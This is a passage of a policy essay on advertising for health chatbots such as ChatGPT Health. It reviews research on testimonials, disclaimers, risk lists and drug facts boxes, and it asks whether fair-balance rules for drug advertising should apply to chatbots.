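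But neither finding proves that identification is the cause. A narrator who describes a good result also gives readers evidence that the treatment works, and they might respond to that instead. *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making* reports two experiments whose testimonials described how patients had chosen a treatment but not how it turned out. These testimonials did not change which treatment readers preferred, which suggests that testimonials persuade largely by reporting good results. Emotion may also contribute. The risk-communication guide describes a study in which highly emotional stories changed people's sense of risk more than milder ones did, while extra detail made no difference.

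The last explanation is that people neglect how often a result occurs. The angina and B-12 experiments support this, because participants saw the rates and stories still changed their answers. The weight-loss study is partial evidence against it, because most people used the average result when Hastak and Mazis told them it in one plain sentence. People seem able to use a rate if the ad states it simply and it describes the result they care about.

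A hypothetical example shows how much accurate testimonials can leave out. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and it prompts 1,000 of them to get a useful test and 50,000 to get a needless one. The company interviews 12 of the 1,000 and publishes their stories, all of them accurate. Readers see 12 successes out of 12, but only 1,000 of the 51,000 people the chatbot prompted to get a test benefited, or about 2%.

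Even a perfectly rational reader could learn little from the page except that such successes happen. If the chatbot were ten times worse at prompting useful tests, the company would still have 100 successes to choose from, and if it were ten times better, the company would have 10,000. The page could look the same in all three cases. The argument for disclosing a rate therefore doesn't depend on people being bad at statistics.

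The 50 needless tests don't necessarily make the chatbot a bad product. If they are cheap blood tests and the useful one finds a cancer, many people would accept them, though they might feel differently about 50 needless biopsies. The example also leaves out people whom the chatbot wrongly tells not to worry, who wouldn't appear on the company's page either.

### Trust in AI medical advice

A testimonial for a chatbot reaches people who already have opinions about AI, and surveys suggest those opinions are mixed. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 44% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 6% of 115 respondents considered AI health information more trustworthy than traditional sources, while 39% considered it less trustworthy.

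People can be wary of AI in general and still trust a particular answer. The best-known evidence is *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025). An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes the method. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine website and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

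They then ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the first, participants did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from doctors. In the second, participants who didn't know the source judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.85 for the doctors' answers, 4.26 for the accurate AI answers and 4.06 for the inaccurate ones. The difference between the doctors' answers and the inaccurate AI answers was not statistically significant, so the study shows that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, not more.

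The word "overtrust" needs qualification. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe," so not all of these answers were wrong. The doctors' answers were short website posts, some badly typed, and the participants were only imagining that they were patients. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones just as hard to spot.

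In a more recent experiment, *But it sounded confident*, participants did better, often recognizing inaccurate chatbot advice. Inaccuracy lowered their trust more than anything else the researchers tested. Whether the chatbot's wording was confident or tentative made little difference, because participants tended to think it sounded confident either way. Detection probably depends on how obvious the errors are, so neither study can give a general rate.

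People rate health advice as less credible when they are told it came from AI rather than a human nurse. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse", described as a custom system trained on medical data. On a five-point scale, average credibility was 3.53 for the human, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI scores were not significantly different. If this holds for marketing, a medical-sounding product name such as "ChatGPT Health" may add little credibility to a chatbot that people already know.

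Landrum's team also found that people who were more skeptical of doctors considered the AI nurse more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT, but it raises the possibility that stories about illnesses doctors missed appeal most to people already inclined to avoid doctors.

None of these experiments tested testimonials for AI products. They measured trust in answers or in sources, so the effect of a story like Bannon's has to be inferred from research on other products. People probably treat a featured result as typical for AI products too, because Hastak and Mazis found this tendency for three very different products. The advantage of a specific number over "results not typical" probably also carries over, since neither finding seems limited to diets or vending machines.

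The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Unlike a fictional supplement, ChatGPT is familiar to most readers, and many have caught it making mistakes, which could make them discount its success stories. But someone who has used it successfully for recipes and emails might find the stories easier to believe, although that experience is almost no evidence of how well it identifies thyroid disease.

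The null result on people's intentions may not apply to AI products. A person who likes a drug's website still has to persuade a doctor to prescribe the drug, but a person who likes Bannon's story can open ChatGPT and type in their own symptoms a minute later. A testimonial too weak to send someone to a doctor might still be strong enough to get them to try ChatGPT.

The FTC could test this by repeating the weight-loss study with the Bannon article. Researchers would show people with unexplained symptoms the article alone, with the disclaimer "not intended for diagnosis," or with a sentence giving an invented percentage of similar users whom ChatGPT had helped. They would then ask participants how many out of 100 people with unexplained symptoms ChatGPT would help.

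## Whether risk statements and disclaimers correct the impression

If the Bannon article gives readers too high an opinion of ChatGPT, OpenAI could add a disclaimer, a list of risks such as overlooked illnesses and needless tests, or figures on how often ChatGPT helps and how often it does harm. Those figures would preferably appear beside comparable figures for people who didn't use it. Companies and regulators often group all three as "disclosures," although numbers have done much better in experiments than disclaimers have.

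### Disclaimers

Federal law already requires a disclaimer on many dietary supplements. A company that says its pills support memory must add that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any ..." Microsoft's disclaimer for Copilot Health is almost the same. Congress's requirement doesn't show that the disclaimer works. When Hastak and Mazis tested a similar notice in a booklet of supplement testimonials, it failed to correct the impression the testimonials left.

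One likely reason is that "not intended for diagnosis" describes the company's purpose, while a sick reader wants to know whether the product can identify her illness. She could believe the disclaimer and still expect ChatGPT to diagnose her correctly.

The wording of an advertisement would matter less if the chatbot itself gave a warning whenever someone asked a medical question. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models do this. They took 500 questions from common online health searches and put each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count. The share of answers with a disclaimer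 fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none.

The decline in disclaimers is real, but it is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of that model's disclaimers were in answers about mental health. Only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions included one, so the rate on that subject had almost no room to fall.

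The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, so a simple average of the four 2025 models would be around 10%.

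Models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of -0.64. AI companies might argue from this that better models need fewer warnings. But newer models tend to be both more accurate and less cautious, so the correlation doesn't show that developers dropped the warnings because the models had stopped making errors.

In a more recent study, disclaimer rates varied widely between models. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. They used an AI model to classify the answers and checked a sample by hand. Overall, 11% of answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or was otherwise unqualified. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models almost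 never did. Grok 4.5, a successor to the model that gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, included one in about half of its answers to patients and caregivers. The two studies used different questions, so the difference may not reflect a change of policy at xAI.

Flathers and colleagues also counted advice to consult a professional, which appeared in 85% of all answers and 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. The human checkers were stricter, finding it in 74% of a sample where the AI classifier found it in 85%. This advice is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor," because it tells people what to do. But the cases included ordinary stress and a person grieving three weeks after losing a spouse, and if nearly every answer includes the advice, readers can't use it to tell whether their own problem is urgent.

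Both teams reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warning an app displays around the conversation. Neither tested whether people who see a disclaimer trust the answer less. The studies do show that a company can't assume its chatbot will repeat the disclaimer from the launch page.

### Lists of risks

People learn something from a list of risks, even when it is presented quickly. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, studied 180 people in Italy, which bans consumer advertising of prescription drugs. Some watched an American commercial for the depression drug Rexulti, which had Italian subtitles and listed the side effects at high speed. Others read an information sheet about depression, and a third group did both. Those who saw only the commercial correctly answered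 an average of 2.09 out of 3 questions about side effects, compared with 1.01 for those who read only the sheet.

The viewers had an advantage on those questions because the researchers based them on the commercial, while the readers' sheet was about the illness. On a broader test of knowledge about depression, the viewers scored lower than the readers, averaging 11.93 correct answers out of 22 against 13.67. A company could therefore meet a duty to list risks and still leave people knowing less about their condition than a plain page of text would.

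A shorter list of risks seems to work better than a full one. *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers from the FDA and RTI International, tested television commercials on 500 people with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched a commercial for a real drug for their condition, with either the complete major statement of risks or only the risks that were serious and that a patient could act on. Some versions added a sentence saying that the drug had other risks.

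Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, reports that the short version cut the number of risks from 17 to 8 for the depression drug Abilify, from 11 to 6 for the sleeping pill Lunesta and from 6 to 4 for the cholesterol drug Crestor. In all three groups, people who heard the short version recalled more of the serious and actionable risks. When they had to pick out those risks from a set of statements, the short version helped significantly only in the depression and insomnia groups, where the researchers had cut the most. In those two groups, it also helped people recognize the drug's benefits.

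Viewers don't learn about the risks that a company leaves out of a shortened list. The added sentence partly made up for this. Between 63% and 70% of people later recognized it, after a correction for guessing, and it didn't interfere with their memory of the rest. That is a much better result than for the booklet notices, although recognizing a sentence is easier than mentioning it unprompted. The sentence was also meant only to let viewers know that the list was incomplete, which is simpler than correcting a claim.

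The FDA's Distraction Study varied three features of a television commercial: whether key words from the spoken risks also appeared on screen, how cheerful the images were, and whether the images were consistent with the risks. On-screen text improved understanding. Cheerful or inconsistent images did not measurably reduce it, which does not support the common complaint that smiling actors distract viewers from the warnings.

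The FDA kept its ban on distracting sounds and images anyway, citing other research. Sullivan's team tested fictional drug websites and found that people who watched a video there recognized fewer of the written risks, which gives the ban some support. People may still take in a warning that an announcer reads aloud over cheerful pictures, but miss one written beside a video they would rather watch.

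People may not reach the warning on a web page. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier studies that found online drug advertising often puts the risks at the end of the page and makes the benefits more eye-catching.

People can understand a risk without letting it affect their decisions. In *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024) measured whether risks affected decisions in a study of 1,007 US adults. Each saw one of four print advertisements for a fictional drug called Altana, whose benefits and risks came from published data on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause severe brain swelling and bleeding. The advertisements described the drug in either words or numbers, and either included the severe side effects or mentioned only the common ones. Participants then answered questions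 on scales from 1 to 5.

| Advertisement | How risky is the drug? | How effective is it? | How likely are you to use or recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, common side effects only | 2.90 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Words, common and severe side effects | 3.38 | 2.77 | 2.49 |
| Numbers, common side effects only | 3.24 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Numbers, common and severe side effects | 3.44 | 2.45 | 2.14 |

In the advertisements that used words, adding the severe side effects made the drug seem riskier and people less willing to use it. But replacing the words with numbers reduced willingness even more, without any mention of brain bleeding. The benefit probably seemed smaller as a number than in words, since ratings of effectiveness also fell. In the advertisements that used numbers, adding the severe side effects made no significant difference in the main analysis, though in a second analysis it made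 the drug seem riskier.

Only 16% of the people invited completed the survey, and Markell and colleagues did not test whether anyone's view of the drug was accurate. A warning that frightens people is also not necessarily a good one. For example, if a similar notice had discouraged Julian Millikan's wife from asking ChatGPT about his breathing, he might have reached the emergency room later.

### Numbers for benefit and harm

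The best-tested way to present such numbers is the drug facts box, developed by the researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin. This one-page table compares people who took a drug with people who took a placebo. In their box for Lunesta, as described by the public radio station WMRA (2014), people who took the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for those who took a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer. A reader can then decide whether those benefits are worth the side effects.

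Schwartz, Woloshin and their team published two randomized trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. One group saw the box in place of the usual brief summary. The second trial gave 219 people advertisements for two heart drugs, and participants in both trials mailed in their answers, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The team found the second trial's participants by dialing random telephone numbers, according to the registry entry, MedPath's *The Drug Facts Box*.

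The differences were unusually large for this field. Dartmouth Medicine reported that in the heartburn trial, 70% of people with the box correctly said that one drug was "a lot more effective" than the other, compared with 8% of people with the brief summary. In the other trial, 72% of people with the box and 9% without it correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. The box also affected choices. One of its developers told WMRA that 68% of people who saw it could choose the objectively better drug, calling this "a really dramatic improvement."

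These gaps exist partly because the comparison group saw a conventional brief summary, which needn't say how much a drug helps, so many of those participants were probably guessing. The trials show that ordinary people can use figures when a company supplies them, but not that this table is better than a well-written sentence. Participants could also study the page at home for as long as they liked, which few people do with an advertisement.

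The placebo column shows how much more often a symptom occurs with the drug than with a placebo, which a list of risks doesn't. If 8% of people on a drug get headaches, that sounds like a side effect until the reader learns that 7% of people on the placebo got them too. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, a separate randomized survey, tested versions of the facts box against standard leaflets and found that they improved readers' understanding of which symptoms a drug causes. Its search of more than 5,000 publications had found no earlier research on whether leaflet readers understand this.

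The column can also show that a product barely works. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that two major trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives the rates of brain swelling and bleeding. Even a complete list of side effects would not have included the finding on benefit. Woloshin is a co-author of the article, so its praise of the box is not independent.

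### When more warnings make a product look safer

A company can weaken a serious warning by adding trivial ones to it. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) demonstrated this in experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full commercial, and half heard a version that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall.

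People who heard the full version remembered more of the major side effects, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that people average what they hear, so adding dry mouth to a list that includes suicidal thoughts lowers their overall impression of the risk. The effect appeared again in print advertisements for Lunesta and the attention-deficit drug Concerta. It was largest in a drug facts box for Abilify, so a table doesn't prevent the effect if it includes too much information.

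The average effect across the experiments was fairly small, at 0.285 standard deviations, and whether it is always a mistake is debatable. Someone rating the "overall severity" of a list may reasonably give a lower score when half the items are mild. But causing headaches as well doesn't make a drug safer, and the result was similar in the Concerta experiment, where one question asked how safe the drug would be to take.

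The data do not fully support the claim that FDA rules have made drugs more marketable. In several of the experiments, adding minor side effects to the list did not directly make the drug more attractive. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect link, in which people who thought the side effects were less severe also liked the drug more.

When researchers printed the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people judged the drug as severely as if they had seen only the major ones. A company could therefore disclose every risk without the minor ones making the major ones seem less serious, if it made clear which risks matter most.

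A warning can also make the seller seem honest. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 Israeli smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and asked how many packs they wanted to buy. Among smokers who expected delivery within a day, those who saw the warning ordered an average of 0.75 packs, compared with 3.00 for those who didn't. Among smokers who expected delivery in three months, the averages were 5.16 packs with the warning and 0.87 without it.

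Two weeks after seeing an advertisement for a hair-loss drug, men who had read a warning that the drug often caused weight gain rated the drug as more attractive and the advertisement as more trustworthy than men who had read no warning. The warning had made no difference to trust on the day they saw the advertisement. The researchers think people forget the particular side effect but keep the impression that the company told them the bad news.

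These results need to be treated with caution. The four studies had between 34 and 76 participants each, and several comparisons only just reached statistical significance. In the cigarette study, the orders varied so much that a few heavy buyers could have produced much of the difference. Backfire effects can also shrink outside the laboratory. Earlier researchers had found that a text-only drug advertisement, written for an experiment, lowered people's opinion of diet and exercise. *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements Can Paradoxically Increase Intentions to Adopt Lifestyle Changes* (Mathur, Gould and Khazeni, 2016) tested for the same effect with real television commercials and 819 adults. It found only a weak version, and people's stated intentions to adopt lifestyle changes rose instead. That is a different kind of backfire from the one in the cigarette study, but it is a good reason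 not to base a rule on that study.

### What a chatbot's risk statement would need

"ChatGPT can make mistakes" is technically a risk statement, but it omits what kind of mistakes, how often they happen, and what the user should do about them. It is closer to "results not typical," which barely changed what people took from testimonials. It could even do some harm if readers of the Bannon article remember that the company seemed modest but forget the warning, though nobody seems to have tested this. A duty that companies could satisfy with this sentence would probably achieve very little, whether it applied only to AI companies or to everyone who advertises health products.

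Copying the drug industry's exhaustive summary of risks would be a mistake, because a long list would dilute the most serious warnings. A complete list of ChatGPT's faults might include outdated information, invented references and clumsy wording alongside missed emergencies. A better list would give two or three serious risks and say what to do about each. One might read, "ChatGPT may tell you not to worry when you need urgent care. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call 911, whatever it says." The warning would have to be on the same page as Bannon's story. If OpenAI told the story in a video, the narrator should say the warning while the words appear on the screen.

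Such a list would still leave readers to guess how often ChatGPT helps, and the heart-drug trial suggests that many would guess far too high. A facts box for a chatbot might look like this, with figures that are entirely invented:

| Of every 1,000 people whose doctors couldn't explain their symptoms | Used the chatbot | Didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Received a correct diagnosis within a year | 60 | 50 |
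| Had an invasive test that found nothing | 40 | 25 |
| Delayed treatment for a serious illness | 6 | 5 |

A company could find 60 true success stories in the first column, but only about 10 of them would be due to the chatbot. The chatbot would also lead to 15 more unnecessary procedures and one more dangerous delay. Readers could see this tradeoff, even if they disagreed about whether to accept it.

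Ashley Alexander's figures lack the second column, which is essential. A 99% success rate at recognizing emergencies doesn't show how many of the people with emergencies would have gone to the hospital anyway. If a rule required only a statistic, companies would choose a flattering one, so the rule would have to specify the outcomes and the comparison, as a drug facts box does.

OpenAI probably couldn't fill in the table yet, because that would take a trial that follows people for months after their conversations. It could instead write, "No study has measured how often ChatGPT finds illnesses that doctors have missed." That sentence has no numbers, but unlike "can make mistakes", it directly addresses what the Bannon article implies.

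Regulators should test any warning on people with unexplained symptoms, interviewing them on the day they read it and again two weeks later. Warning tests usually measure the immediate reaction, so a delayed effect can "fly under the radar," as INSEAD Knowledge's *Warnings about risky side effects can boost sales* puts it. The second interview would show whether people still remembered the warning or only the story of the woman whose life ChatGPT saved.

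## How far a health chatbot resembles a prescription drug

A facts box makes sense for a chatbot only if chatbots resemble drugs in the ways that justify one. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, see at least a partial resemblance, since they cite the US rules on drug promotion as a model for disclosures about AI-generated medical content. Applied to chatbot advertising, the argument from analogy runs roughly as follows:

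1. A prescription drug can seriously harm the people who take it.
2. Those people can't judge for themselves how safe or effective it is.
3. The company that sells it knows much more about this than they do.
4. A patient who recovered is easier to put in an advertisement than a patient the drug harmed.
5. For these reasons, drug advertisements should balance benefits with risks.
6. All of this is also true of health chatbots.
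7. Therefore, advertisements for health chatbots should balance benefits with risks too.

### Serious harm

DeVerna's team describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in the hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can be sure what ChatGPT told him. Even if it recommended bromide outright, single cases like this one and Bannon's are a poor guide to how often chatbots harm or help people.

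The best-known error rate comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February, less than seven weeks after OpenAI launched the product. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to cases that patients could have monitored at home, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

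ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses, but that rate doesn't represent emergencies in general. The responses came from four cases about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. When the team tested ChatGPT Health on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none in 128 responses.

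The format of the test also affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic versions of the same cases. In the original format, the models understated the urgency of the four emergency cases 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might, the models did so 50% of the time if they could answer in prose and 21% of the time if they had to answer with a single letter.

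In every "miss" among the prose answers, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours." A physician who checked some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. The researchers haven't shown that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it wasn't available where they worked and they couldn't test it. But a rate that varies between 17% and 50% depending on the format of the answer should not yet go on a label.

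Another of Ramaswamy's findings doesn't depend on how anyone scores urgency. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user is suicidal. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient mentioned thinking about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same patient also supplied normal lab results.

Tests of newer models are less alarming but narrower. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. An older physician-led test, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), found that 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 5% of Claude's were unsafe. The two studies used different questions, so the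 figures don't show how much the models improved.

Newer models still tend to give advice before they know enough. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which the patient revealed symptoms in stages. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only a third of the time, even though the researchers had told them to be safe and action-oriented. The researchers had also told them to be brief, which may have discouraged some questions. Many of the other answers recommended care too soon, which is usually less dangerous than reassuring the patient too soon.

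Chatbots appear to do worse in real conversations than in most of these tests. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected chat histories up to February 2026 from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of 15,555 health conversations and classed 21% to 26% of them as high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and existing conditions, and 8% to 12% for general health information. The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, whereas a reader of OpenAI's announcements would expect it to fall.

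That trend may be partly an artifact. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to fail, and people may bring harder questions to models they trust more. No clinician scored the conversations, and a risky answer doesn't necessarily lead to injury. But the study does identify a danger that tests of single questions miss. When Gemini was also given what users had revealed in earlier chats, it rated about a quarter of the conversations it had considered safe as unsafe for that person. Fasting, for example, is much riskier for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

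OpenAI could object that a chatbot, unlike a pill, harms nobody until the user acts on what it says. This objection is good when the chatbot raises a false alarm, because a doctor usually assesses the user before ordering a biopsy. It is much weaker when the chatbot tells someone not to worry, because nobody reviews the decision to stay home. Chatbots can therefore do serious harm, but nobody knows how often they do.

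### Whether users can judge the advice

Economists call health care a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after receiving it. If a chatbot tells someone to rest and her headache goes away, she doesn't know whether the advice was sound or she was lucky.

The best evidence on how well the public uses chatbots comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any method and mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew.

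When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than these users, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

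Part of the problem was that users left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and many users didn't include it in their answer. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users finally listed, so users were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

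These models are now old, and the participants were reading about an illness rather than having one. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully. Still, the study strongly supports the claim that users can't judge the advice. It also shows why a model's score when tested without users is a poor basis for an advertisement, since a company could truthfully advertise 94.9% for a product whose users did worse than people without it.

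### What the company knows

OpenAI knows more about ChatGPT's answers than users do. It automatically monitors billions of health messages a week for possible factual errors, and physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company. OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitoring flags an answer.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. They usually test models through a programming interface because copying thousands of answers from the ChatGPT website by hand takes too long. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges of Auditing* that researchers have no practical way to reproduce at scale what a consumer sees, especially when the chatbot draws on medical records and earlier conversations.

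OpenAI knows much less about what happens to patients. When a drug harms someone, a doctor can file a report, and regulators can look for patterns across thousands of reports. DeVerna and colleagues point out that no such system exists for chatbots, and that a user who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation. So if the law required OpenAI only to disclose what it knows, readers would learn how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong but not how often they hurt anyone.

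The same lack of records makes the benefits easier to dramatize than the harms. Bannon knows that ChatGPT helped her, but a person it failed may not know. Journalists and injury lawsuits do give harms plenty of attention, as OpenAI could point out, but drugs also attract bad press and lawsuits, and that doesn't excuse their advertisements from listing the risks.

### The problem of over-the-counter drugs

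Even if chatbots have all four features, their advertisements don't necessarily need fair balance, because ibuprofen has the same features and the fair-balance rule doesn't apply to over-the-counter drugs. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, buyers can't judge the risk, the manufacturer knows more than they do, and a commercial can show a grandfather playing football again. Either something else justifies the rule, or the law is inconsistent.

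One possible distinguishing feature of prescription drugs is that people can't use them safely without a professional's supervision. Health chatbots fit this description awkwardly. People use them without supervision, but no regulator has decided that this is unsafe.

A better reply is that ibuprofen comes in a box with printed warnings, so a buyer who saw only the commercial can still read the risks before she takes a tablet. ChatGPT has no package label, and the earlier studies of disclaimers found that chatbots often answer medical questions without them. The advertisement may be the last place where a company can be required to tell a new user about the risks. This is a reason to require balance in chatbot advertising, but it would be a weaker one if the chatbot itself gave good warnings.

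### No fixed composition and no label

A drug company makes the same pill for years, whereas OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. ChatGPT's answers to the same question also vary. Pu's team asked GPT-5.3 each of 50 patient questions three times, and two answers to the same question shared only about 65% of the medical concepts that either one added.

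This makes a risk statement harder to keep accurate, but a company could name the model and the test date and update the figures with each major release. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test within weeks of the launch, and OpenAI already compares its own models on health questions. Monthly updates would be a serious burden only if each needed a new clinical trial.

Chatbots also have too many uses for any list of their risks to be complete. The drug rule avoids this problem by requiring advertisers to disclose only the risks that relate to the advertised use. Under a similar rule, if OpenAI published Bannon's story, it would have to say how ChatGPT performs on unexplained symptoms, but not on insurance forms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's results suggest that this would cover much of the danger, because high-risk answers are most common for symptoms and existing conditions.

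The missing label is a much bigger difference. By the time a company advertises a drug, it has run trials, and the FDA has approved a label listing the side effects. Fair balance mostly requires the company to copy from that label, but a chatbot company has nothing to copy from. A balance rule for chatbots would therefore have to require tests as well as disclosure, or companies could comply by admitting that they don't know the risks.

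The lack of a prescriber, however, strengthens the case for fair balance, because a chatbot may influence whether a patient sees a doctor at all. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Search engines, books, supplements and doctors

A company that dislikes the comparison with drugs might compare its chatbot to a search engine instead. People have looked up symptoms online for decades, and Bean's control group, most of whom searched or used their own knowledge, did at least as well as the people with chatbots. But online results are often inconsistent and can make rare, severe illnesses look likely, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health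 tools spark safety debate* reports that the technology advocate Anil Dash thought ChatGPT Health was a bad idea but called it "very often pretty accurate," especially compared with WebMD or Reddit.

A chatbot differs from a search engine mainly in giving the user one answer about her own case instead of pages to compare. A medical book resembles a chatbot even less, because its text is the same for every reader, and each has to decide whether a chapter applies to her. Any doctor can also read the whole book and report its mistakes, while nobody can read all of ChatGPT's answers. But if a search company published stories about users who had found a cancer through its results, those stories would raise much the same problem as Bannon's.

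Chatbots resemble doctors more in what they do than in how society controls them. A chatbot may interpret symptoms and weigh treatments, but it can't examine anyone and has no license that could be revoked. Doctors don't have to follow fair-balance rules when they advertise, but licensing and malpractice law give patients protection that chatbot users lack.

Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, offer a more useful way to choose between comparisons, based on what a tool's maker promises. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and medicine and studied more than 100 policy documents. They compare a tool whose maker guarantees relief from a particular problem to an over-the-counter drug, or to primary care if the maker is also responsible for delivering the treatment well or referring the patient elsewhere. They compare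 a tool whose maker promises only to make healthy people feel better to a nutritional supplement, or to a yoga instructor if the quality of the session matters as much as the method.

The most important risks depend on what the tool promises. For drug-like and care-like tools, the experts worried mainly about safety and whether the tool worked. For the other two, they worried that people would use the tool in place of a doctor or their friends.

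OpenAI's marketing places ChatGPT in more than one category. Its disclaimers describe something like a yoga instructor, who supports your health but guarantees nothing, and Blake's story about organizing medical records fits that description fairly well. In Bannon's story, ChatGPT looks more like a very good primary care doctor. Under Cooper's approach, the statement beside Blake's story should tell people not to put off seeing a doctor, and the one beside Bannon's should say how often ChatGPT gets such cases wrong.

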